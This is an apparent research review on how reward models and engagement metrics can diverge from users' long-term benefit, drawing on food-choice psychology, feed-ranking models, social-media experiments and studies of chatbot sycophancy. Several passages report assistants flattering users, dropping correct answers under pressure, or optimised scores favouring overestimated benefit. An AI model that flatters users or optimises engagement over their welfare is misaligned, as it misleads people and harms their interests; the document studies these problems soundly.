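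This view can explain how different reasons lead to the same choice of lunch, but its flexibility is also a weakness. Researchers can make a weighted sum fit almost any choice if they can add qualities and change the weights after seeing the choice. Berkman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes behaviour difficult to predict.

### More time can mean less healthy choices

In *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices*, Köster, Buabang and colleagues (2023) tested the common view that the urge for tasty food arrives quickly and that people need time to overcome it. They controlled how long people had to decide. Earlier studies had mostly let people choose at their own pace, so slow decisions in those studies may have been slow because they were difficult.

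In the first experiment, 161 participants had between 0.4 and 2 seconds to choose between a healthy food and a tastier one. The odds of choosing the healthy food fell as the time increased (odds ratio 0.52). In the second experiment, 318 people chose the healthy food 22% of the time when they had to answer within 1 second, and 17% when they had to wait 2 seconds and answer before 3 seconds had passed.

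Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra healthy choices may have been mistakes. Participants preferred the tasty food overall, and time pressure may have made them worse at choosing what they preferred. Random errors would push the healthy share up toward 50%. In the accumulation model, lowering the threshold by only 20% would raise that share from 17% to 22%.

Drawing attention to health had a larger effect. In the second experiment, people who had just rated foods for healthiness alone chose the healthy option 27% of the time, compared with 16% for those who had rated both healthiness and taste. The effect was similar with short and long deadlines. Köster and colleagues could not tell whether the ratings had made health more noticeable or made people care about it more.

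Developers could apply these findings to collecting preference labels, although choosing a snack in three seconds is very different from judging career advice. More time may help a judge notice consequences she had missed. But if she has noticed them and still gives more weight to how pleasant a reply is, more time could make her choose the pleasant reply more reliably. Asking her to consider the user's next year before she compares the replies might help more than giving her more time.

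### A reward model with two outputs

A reward model can produce two scores for each reply. The developer would fit one output to what people like when they read the reply, and the other to evidence about what helped them later. Training would then raise

score = w₁ × immediate approval + w₂ × predicted later benefit

In the craft-box case, the response with the arithmetic scores higher than the one with the praise when w₂ is more than two-thirds of w₁. The woman's own ratio was 0.6, so the praise scores higher, and a single score fitted to her choices would not show that ratio. If the model outputs the two values separately, the developer can see the conflict and choose another ratio.

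The weights matter mainly when approval and benefit conflict. Hutcherson and Tusche simulated people with different weights, who differed widely in how often they chose the healthier food when the other food was tastier, but hardly at all when one food was both tastier and healthier. A correct spreadsheet formula is better for both approval and benefit, so tests on spreadsheets would miss a change in w₂, just as they could miss a change in the weight on thumbs-up.

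Noise in judges' impressions also affects the scores, which makes equal weights misleading. In the accumulation model, the score difference equals twice the threshold times the difference in value, divided by the square of the noise. Suppose two replies differ as much in later benefit as in immediate pleasantness, but judges' impressions of later benefit are twice as noisy. At the same threshold, a gap of 0.8 on the approval output then corresponds to a gap of 0.2 on the benefit output. A developer who set both weights to 1 would give later benefit a quarter of the intended influence.

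Making the better option more pleasant can also improve choices, without changing the weights. Köster and colleagues suggest offering people food that is both healthy and tasty, and an assistant could similarly make its honest replies more pleasant. At the woman's own ratio of 0.6, praise is worth 1.4 to her. If the assistant presented the same arithmetic warmly enough to give her 2 units now, it would be worth more to her than the praise, and the assistant would not need to overrule her preferences.

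The comparison with a dieter is imperfect because the developer chooses w₁ and w₂ for its users, who bear the loss if it chooses badly. A dieter lives with the results of her own weights, which shift with her hunger and surroundings, and she can change what she eats if she feels her health getting worse. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self wants only what is good for the short-run selves, but a company also wants revenue, so it is more like a separate party with its own interests. The benefit output also differs from the user's far-sighted self, because it is a prediction fitted to somebody's evidence about what helps.

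A trained policy also optimises its score much more strongly than a dieter pursues her idea of a good lunch. The person choosing between the sundae and the apple still picks the apple 31% of the time, but a strongly optimised policy almost never gives the lower-scoring reply. Strong optimisation also favours replies whose benefit is overestimated. Suppose many replies are equally good and the benefit output misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The higher score of two replies then overstates the benefit by 0.56 on average, and the highest of a thousand overstates it by 3.2.

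## When more engagement means less benefit

To fit a reward model output that predicts later benefit, a company needs evidence about what helped people, but platforms usually have far more data on how long people stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out when time spent is a reasonable substitute for benefit and when it misleads. The platform in its model aims only to make its users happy, but goes wrong by treating what people do as evidence of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips while the guests hope somebody will take the bowl away.

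### Two selves in one session

In the model, a user looks through a feed of posts or videos one at a time. Like Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doer, she has a far-sighted self and an impulsive one. The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next. If not, the far-sighted self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, a word for food that is hard to stop eating.
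- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the far-sighted self still wants more. They call this span.
- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the far-sighted self while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time that one item takes.

A session starts with items that she wants. She sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each gives her v̄ − W more than she would have got elsewhere. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost her W each. She sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, or p/(1 − p) on average. Adding the two parts gives

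expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The far-sighted self also decides whether to open the app at all, and she stays away if her expected utility is negative.

Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average. The table gives her utility in two cases. In the first, items are worth 2 to her on average, however moreish they are. In the second, their average value rises with moreishness, with v̄ = 2 + 0.8p.

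| p | Items per session | Utility if v̄ = 2 | Utility if v̄ = 2 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 13.6 | she has quit | 0 |

When v̄ stays at 2, each unwanted item lowers her utility by one unit. A platform that tracks session length would see it double from five items to ten as p rises, and would take this for steady improvement. If p rises any further, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. This could explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

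When value rises with p, longer sessions benefit the user at first. Her utility peaks at 6 when p is 0.5, and removing all temptation would reduce it to 5. Beyond the peak, engagement keeps growing while her utility falls. Engagement reaches its maximum when p is about 0.90, where she again gets nothing from her visits.

### Why session lengths cannot separate the two cases

Suppose a change to the feed raises the average session from five items to six while v̄ stays at 2. If the change made the user want more of the content, raising q from 0.8 to 5/6 with p at zero, her utility has risen from 5 to 6. If it instead raised p from 0 to 0.5, her utility has fallen from 5 to 4. The platform records an average of six items in both cases.

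Even a complete record of session lengths would not show how much users benefit, because swapping p and q does not change the distribution of lengths. For content with a v̄ of 4, the user's utility is 14 if p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, but only 2 if the values are swapped. Sessions average six items in both cases.

Engagement can also be misleading when p is zero and the user has perfect self-control. Suppose someone wants to mend a tap. A single clear video is worth 3 to her and takes time she values at 1, so she gains 2. A series that spreads the same instructions over five videos, each worth 1.2, keeps her five times as long, but she gains only 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement isn't the best for the user, it has either a higher p than the best content or both a higher q and a lower v̄.

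They also prove that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, that v̄ stays within 0.05 of 2, and that the best content for a user would hold her for five items. Maximising engagement then reduces her benefit by at most about 0.6 units out of roughly 5. A platform needs evidence other than session lengths to check these conditions.

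Experiments with the app's design can supply some evidence. Suppose v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8 again, and the platform replaces one item in ten with a suggested break, which has no value, tempts nobody and leaves the user's wish for content unchanged. If p was 0.8 before the change, the average session shrinks from 9 items to 8.1 and her utility rises from 1 to 1.9. If p was zero, the breaks don't shorten her sessions, and her utility falls from 5 to 4.4. A large drop in use after the platform introduces breaks is therefore a sign of moreish content. Another sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, since those with better things to do quit first. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest surveying users.

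### What the model leaves out

The user in this model knows her average benefit from a visit and stays away when it is negative. Real users may misjudge it. If p is 0.9 and v̄ is 2, each visit leaves a user 4 units worse off on average. But if she believes p is 0.8, she expects to gain 1 unit and keeps coming back. The platform would then never get the warning that users provide by quitting "cold turkey".

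Her tastes also stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that models of addictive drugs let today's use affect what a person wants tomorrow, and that theirs does not. She also doesn't learn or get bored over several visits. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) adds boredom by modeling a user whose interest falls as she consumes more. Under that assumption, pushing too much content today can reduce engagement later, so even a platform that aims only to maximize its own engagement has a reason to suggest breaks.

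Another assumption of the model is that the feed draws each item at random from the same pool. In practice, the feed responds to what a user has just done, so she can influence what she sees next.

### What it costs a user to steer

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how patient a user has to be for steering an algorithm by refusing items to be worthwhile. In the model, the user's far-sighted self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm maximises total engagement and uses her refusals to infer what kind of user she is.

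One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. If enough users share her tastes, they can get calm music from the start by refusing the singer often enough. If most users want the singer, she has to set herself apart by refusing. She gives up 8 now and gets 10 instead of 8 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, refusing leaves her better off if 10γ is greater than 8.

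Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the user takes into account. It has to exceed

value of the better option / (value of the better option − value of the tempting option)

Here that is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 steps. If the singer were worth 9.5, it would be 20 steps. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps offering that singer. The user's loss per song is small, but her total loss grows for as long as she uses the service.

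An easy way to object would help. Suppose that clicking a button takes 0.5 in effort and tells the algorithm that she doesn't want this. The horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.25, partly because she can click the button and still listen to the singer some of the time. The calculation assumes that she knows what each option is worth to her and that the algorithm correctly interprets her behaviour. A user who doesn't know what each option is worth to her might never begin to steer.

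### Inferring benefit from return visits

Instead of relying on users to object, a platform could look at when they come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a visit makes later visits more likely for two reasons. The impulsive pull of moreish content fades quickly, while the effect of useful content lasts. All four researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In their model, the rate at which a user visits is

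base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁d₁e^(−d₁s) + a₂d₂e^(−d₂s))

where s is the time since each visit. The first term in the brackets represents the impulsive pull and the second the effect of usefulness. The sizes a₁ and a₂ depend on what the user saw, and d₁ and d₂ determine how fast each effect fades. In most of the simulations d₁ was 4 and d₂ was 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive pull remained, compared with 37% of the effect of usefulness.

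Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the two effects can be separated using the timing of visits if they fade at different speeds. In simulations, recommending by estimated usefulness achieved the maximum utility of 0.5. When moreishness and usefulness conflicted even slightly, recommending by engagement achieved little more than half of that, which is hardly better than the 0.25 that an item unrelated to what the user valued would have scored.

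The method needs a lot of data. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many visits. A platform could pool data from similar users, but it would have to know which users were similar. The proof also requires that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds adapt to the timing of past visits.

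The larger problem is that Agarwal and colleagues assume only useful content has lasting effects. They leave long-term addiction out of their model, so their method would count a habit that lasts for weeks as usefulness.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

The theory implies that a feed ranked by engagement could keep people using it longer without showing them more of what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

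The table compares the ranked tweets with the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

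Twitter's own experiments had already found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users said they liked the ranked tweets only very slightly more overall, and liked the political ones less. This fits the theory fairly well, but it does not show that the political tweets kept people there, because Milli and colleagues did not measure the time spent on each topic.

The ratings also don't measure benefit directly. In the 2025 journal version, Milli and colleagues note that what people say they want may not predict what they do, and that participants may give the answers they think researchers want. Participants rated each tweet just after reading it, so the ratings record immediate approval, although in a calmer setting than ordinary scrolling. When the researchers picked the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, the selection was less angry and less partisan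 than Twitter's ranking, but it contained about as much hostility toward the other political side. Overall hostility fell almost entirely because the selection had fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

A newer audit suggests that some kinds of engagement are much worse guides than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' personal values, such as tradition or concern for others, with the values expressed in their feeds in late 2024. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' own, at −0.15.

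Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched the user's values, but replies did not, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total if every other event counted as one like. Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

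### Paying people to use social media less

A rating of a single tweet can't show whether people spend more time on social media than they would choose in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this for *Digital Addiction* (2021) in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, these participants used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that. Present use therefore affects later use, whereas the Kleinberg model has fixed tastes. So habit can bring people back for weeks, which is a problem for any method that treats lasting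 effects as a sign of usefulness.

A separate random group could set daily time limits, most of which they could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who were simply enjoying themselves would have had little reason to want the limits. Participants were also slightly naive, since those who received no treatment underestimated their future use by about 4%.

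Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no problems with self-control. This is more than double the effect of the time limits because, in their model, each day's overuse also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. The participants had volunteered, and surveys had guided them through setting the limits, so simply adding time limits to an app would probably reduce use by less.

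A share of 31% does not mean that people would be better off without social media. In the Kleinberg example with v̄ at 2, unwanted items make up 31% of a session when p is about 0.69, but the user still gains 2.75 of a possible 5 units. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents per excess hour. The loss across all American users is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

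The averages also hide large differences between participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that made its feed less tempting for everyone would help the most affected group most and might make the feed slightly duller for the least affected.

The effects on wellbeing were small. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people overuse social media by their own standards than that overuse makes them unhappy. However, six weeks of reduced use may be too short to tell whether it does.

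### From feeds to chatbots

A feed supplies the next item automatically, but a chatbot user normally has to write another message, which gives the far-sighted self a chance to stop. For requests such as a spreadsheet formula, p is probably low. Developers can raise it by having the chatbot end replies with an offer to continue or a list of suggested questions. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a user picks the next video from several previews. If each suggestion has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a list of three has a 49% chance that at least one will. The list may also contain a question the user is glad to ask, so more clicks on suggestions could mean either more benefit or less.

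A user who asks an assistant how to mend a tap may leave after one message if the answer is complete, but send four more if it is vague. Counting messages would reward the vague answer. It would also reward errors that users argue with, much as counting replies may reward posts that annoy people. Shirali points out that whether a long conversation is a good sign depends on the user's purpose. It may be good for a student who wants to learn and bad for an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot that offers constant validation might keep its users talking while delaying their progress.

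Steering a chatbot could be easier than steering a feed, because a user can say what she wants, which may take no more effort than pressing Shirali's button. But the woman with the craft-box plan has no reason to ask for less praise if she believes it is accurate.

Her case also shows that the Kleinberg model, in which unwanted content only wastes a user's time, leaves out much of the harm a chatbot can do. She could read one flattering reply, close the app after a minute and lose her savings over the following year, so a shorter session would not have protected her. Her far-sighted self would not quit the app in response either, because she won't learn whether the advice was good until long after she has taken it.

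Until then she may well return often, as Zhu and colleagues predicted for simulated users who heard only agreement. A method based on return visits could then count the flattery as useful. Return visits are more informative when people quickly learn whether an answer was good, as with a recipe or code.

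## When the healthy option depends on context

A company that knew exactly how much each past reply had helped its user could still misuse the information. It might calculate that criticism helps more than comfort on average, then train its assistant to criticise everyone, including users whom comfort would help more. Whether eating cake is a mistake similarly depends on who eats it and when, but psychologists have often simplified food choices by treating salad as the disciplined choice and cake as a lapse.

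### Why eating cake need not be a failure

Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, object to defining self-control as giving up pleasure. On their account, a person fails at self-control when she makes a choice that she expects to regret and that violates a long-term goal she cares about more than the immediate one. A man who loves cake, doesn't care about calories and expects no regret has not failed by ordering it, but a new vegetarian who gives in to a grilled chicken salad has, even if the alternative was a less healthy pizza.

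An observer therefore can't tell from food choice alone whether someone's self-control has failed, but researchers have usually judged it that way. Vosgerau and colleagues reviewed 291 experiments on food and self-control from 125 papers published between 1998 and 2018. In 95.9% of the experiments, researchers counted tasty food as a sign of failure, healthy food as a sign of success, or both. In two-thirds, they assumed without evidence that participants were torn between pleasure and health. None of the papers measured anticipated regret.

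Vosgerau and colleagues studied how ordinary people see such choices by telling 413 participants that a "Mr. A" had ordered either chocolate cake or fruit salad. Of those told he chose the cake, 61.5% thought he would not see it as a failure of self-control. In a second experiment, 805 participants also learned about his goals. Some read that either he was limiting his calories or his doctor had told him to avoid acidic fruit because of heartburn, and that he was sure he would regret his choice. The table shows how many thought he would see the choice as a failure.

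| Mr. A's situation | Chose cake | Chose fruit salad |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict with his goals, no regret expected | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Conflict with his goals, regret expected | 81.7% | 62.0% |

Telling participants about the regret in the second experiment almost gave them the answer. Vosgerau and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their argument is theoretical and doesn't depend on such results.

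Vosgerau and colleagues also ran an experiment with real choices, in which 93 students at a Korean university chose between a cinema voucher worth about $9 and a pen worth about $1. For some students the voucher was valid only on the Saturday before exam week, and for the others only on the Saturday after it. Students expected to regret taking the earlier voucher more (4.57 against 3.18 on a seven-point scale), and fewer of them took it (53% against 82%). The voucher was worth the same in both groups, so a fixed value for "cinema" could not predict both results. The researchers count the 53% who took the earlier voucher as failures of self-control, but this assumes that the film conflicted with an important goal for each of them, and some may have expected little regret.

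*Response to Commentaries on Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure* (Scopelliti, Vosgerau and Huh, 2019) answers two commentaries published with the article. Lamberton described conflicts between ideals, such as that of an unfaithful partner who values honesty above all but expects to regret confessing, and so would regret following the higher goal. Scopelliti and colleagues replied that honesty and keeping the relationship are generally equally important, so this is not a conflict about self-control. Their reply preserves their definition, but it means that someone must establish which goal matters more to a person before her regret can be taken as a sign of failed self-control. Mochon and Schwartz stressed the need to check that experiments measure what researchers think they measure. Scopelliti and colleagues agreed, and added that researchers tend to accept a measure once published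 work has used it.

A later commentary, *Two Ways of Thinking About Self-Control* (Moayery, 2021), pointed out that people may not notice a conflict at all. A man on a dinner date may be so busy making a good impression that he forgets his diet when the dessert menu comes. Because he expects no regret, his choice is not a self-control failure under the definition, although he might well call it one later.

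Asking users of a chat assistant whether they expect to regret a choice would miss such lapses. It would also miss mistakes caused by false beliefs, such as trusting unearned praise for a business plan.

### Regretting too much restraint

People can also regret choosing the supposedly sensible option. Keinan and Kivetz (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, use "hyperopia", the medical word for long-sightedness, to mean putting work, saving and duty ahead of enjoyment too often. They asked 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure, and to rate their present regret from 1 to 7. Some recalled a choice from the previous week and others one from at least five years earlier.

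| What they had chosen | Regret about last week's choice | Regret about a choice five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Keinan and Kivetz think that guilt about indulgence fades, while the feeling of missing out persists or grows. The ratings fit this account. Guilt about choosing pleasure was 3.4 for recent choices and 1.7 for old ones, while the feeling of missing out after choosing work was 2.9 for recent choices and 4.3 for old ones. But each group had only about 16 people, and they picked their own examples. People may be more likely to remember an evening of work from five years ago if it made them miss something important, such as a friend's wedding.

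A comparison of regrets about winter breaks avoids part of this problem, because everyone considered the same kind of event. Among 69 students, those who thought about the previous week's break mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those who thought about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. Regrets about too much self-control were even stronger among 24 alumni who had graduated 40 years earlier. But the researchers recruited the alumni at a reunion, and people whose lives had gone badly because they studied too little may have been less likely to attend.

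Thinking about distant regret also changed what people chose. Keinan and Kivetz had 122 students choose between a lottery ticket for a $30 drugstore voucher and one for a subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of those who first considered what they would regret in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered what they would regret the next day. Among students who weren't asked about regret, 40% chose the magazine, so people seem to think of the near future unless prompted to look further.

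None of this means that indulgence is usually the better choice. Keinan and Kivetz accept that longtime smokers and compulsive shoppers are likely to regret their habits. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) suggests that timing matters. It combined four datasets with a total of 32,049 reports from 559 people, who recorded during their daily lives what they wanted, how much it conflicted with a personal goal, and how far they acted on it.

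People who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control were no better than others at refusing desires that conflicted with their goals (coefficient −0.03, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.10). But they acted more on desires that caused no conflict (coefficient 0.24, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.39). Wenzel and colleagues call this pattern strategic indulgence. For example, a student might go out with friends in a quiet week and stay at home before an exam.

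People who practised strategic indulgence tended to be in a better mood, mainly because they felt less bad rather than happier. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had already explored the idea in two of the datasets, and in the other two the link between self-control and strategic indulgence was not statistically significant. The study is also correlational, and people in a good mood may find it easier to choose when to indulge.

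### Comfort or challenge

A chat assistant faces the same difficulty when two people in different situations send it the same message. Suppose that each writes, "I've made up my mind, and I just need someone to tell me it will be all right." One is a grieving widow who has decided to give away her husband's clothes. The other is about to put his savings into a friend's new cryptocurrency. The assistant can comfort the user or challenge the decision, with these invented later benefits:

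| Reply | Grieving user | Reckless investor |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | +2 | −2 |
| Challenge | −2 | +2 |

Both users prefer comfort at the time. Let them like it by 1 unit more than a challenge.

Suppose the developer gives each type of reply one fixed value for immediate approval and one for later benefit, then adds the two with weights w₁ and w₂. If half of the users are grieving and half are investors, comfort and challenge both have an average later benefit of 0. Comfort gets more immediate approval, so every user receives it, however large w₂ is.

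If 80% of the users are investors, the average later benefit is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or +1.2, for a challenge and −1.2 for comfort. The assistant challenges everyone, including the grieving, if w₂ is above about 0.42 times w₁, and comforts everyone, including the investors, if it is below that. Comforting the grieving and challenging the investors would give each user a later benefit of 2 units, but no pair of weights produces that policy, so the developer can only choose which group to treat badly.

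Letting users set their own weights would not solve this either. If the widow told the assistant to care only about her long-term benefit, it would challenge her because it would rely on an average dominated by investors. She would be 4 units worse off than if she had asked for whatever felt nicest.

### What a reward model can learn from the conversation

Real reward models are more capable than this example suggests. They score a reply together with the conversation before it, so the score for comfort can be high in one conversation and low in another. Let g be 1 for a grieving user and 0 for an investor. The advantage of comfort over challenge is then

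later benefit of comfort − later benefit of challenge = −4 + 8g

The term 8g is an interaction, meaning the effect of comfort depends on who receives it. A neural network can learn this easily if g can be inferred from the conversation. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, the labels only need to show that comfort is better in conversations about bereavement and worse in those about reckless investments.

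But often the conversation doesn't reveal g. Suppose the assistant guesses the user's situation from cues such as the time of night and acts on its guesses. If it is right about each group 90% of the time, the average benefit is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2, or 1.6. If it is right only 70% of the time, the average falls to 0.8. When 80% of the users are investors, challenging everyone gives an average of 1.2, so acting on the guesses is better only if they are right more than 80% of the time.

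The assistant could instead ask what the user has decided. Even if annoyance at the question took 0.2 units from each user, the average would be 1.8. A judge who compares single replies may still prefer one that answers at once, so training could discourage a useful question.

Even when the conversation mentions the cryptocurrency, the reward model will give higher scores to replies that comfort investors if the judges prefer them. To label the replies well, a judge would need to know the user's goals and history, and ideally what happened afterwards.

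### Answers, reassurance and long sessions

A user's goal is often unclear when they ask for help with schoolwork. "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" could come from a student with an exam on Friday or from her father checking her homework. The student would probably learn more from a hint, since AI help can leave people feeling more competent than they are. Her father only wants the answer. She may also want only the answer once she has solved the problem herself. Choosing a tutor role would make her goal clear, at least until her needs change.

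Whether reassurance is good for a user depends on their history as well as their goals. Telling a patient that most lumps like hers are harmless may help her sleep before a test. But if she has already asked nine times and is putting off the test, the same reassurance may help her avoid it. An assistant without memory of the earlier conversations can't tell which situation she is in.

Anthropic found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with Claude. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back. Anthropic used these findings in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Context is especially likely to be missing in conversations about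 relationships, because the assistant hears only one side. If a user describes her partner as controlling, support could help her leave a dangerous home or reinforce an unfair view of an ordinary quarrel.

A limit on session length would treat very different people alike. The user in a three-hour conversation may be a programmer finishing a project, someone who can't sleep, or a lonely person avoiding friends. Someone who talks to a fictional character all evening during a holiday may be indulging at a good time, in Wenzel and colleagues' sense. She may regret doing the same the night before an exam, and an assistant that knows about the exam could mention it.

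A long conversation gives the assistant more context, but it can also make it harder for the assistant to change course. In late 2025, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations that earlier models had begun, to test whether they would correct the earlier models' sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy.

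### When training against sycophancy goes too far

Agreeing with a user is correct when they have good evidence and sycophantic when they have none. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. But a developer who trains against agreement may get the opposite error, a model that resists users who are right.

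*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in two situations. If a model answered a question correctly, the user then suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason. If it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1 abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when given evidence.

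The researchers then trained the models to keep their correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama-3.1 give in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model correct itself in response to evidence 53.7 points less often. Before this training, Llama-3.1 answered about 63% of these questions correctly. If users pressured the model after every correct answer and presented evidence after every wrong one, the training would preserve about 21 correct answers in every 100 conversations and prevent about 20 corrections.

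Training on both kinds of example worked better. The models became both firmer under pressure and more responsive to evidence in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, so the two aims are sometimes compatible. Ma and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to be selective about when they change their answers, instead of simply suppressing changes.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with an answer suggested by either the user or a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

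Half of the trustworthy source's suggestions were correct and half were wrong. Opus 5 accepted 27% of them, so it accepted at most 54% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98%, including at least 96% of the wrong ones. Neither model distinguished well between correct and wrong suggestions, although accepting a wrong answer from a textbook is more excusable than accepting one from a user who offers no evidence.

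This comparison doesn't show that training against sycophancy caused Opus 5's stubbornness, because the models differ in many other ways. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad acknowledge that one model may hold its answers more confidently. Their evidence from changes to a single model is stronger. Instructions that warned models against deferring to the user reduced deference to both users and trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 among the frontier models). In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections.

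They also found little evidence that the models' answers were aimed at pleasing anyone. A user's false belief swayed the answers about as much even when the models were told that only an independent grader would see their answers. If factual sycophancy is partly a tendency to treat whatever appears in the conversation as true, reducing the reward for users' approval may not remove it.

A model's willingness to accept correct suggestions also depends on how it was trained to resist sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections. Models trained to reason about their uncertainty accepted 64.8–79.6% and still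 resisted sycophancy well. However, the user gave no evidence for the corrections, so there was some reason not to accept them.

Instructions against sycophancy can also backfire. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates. Telling Claude Haiku and Claude Opus not to be sycophantic made them disagree with the user more than they did without any instruction, while the same approach made Llama more sycophantic.

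Giving the model space to think may reduce the conflict. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. When the model has enough room, suppressing one no longer suppresses the other, and pushback from the user leads to more self-correction than sycophancy. Some tests that require short replies may therefore exaggerate the trade-off.

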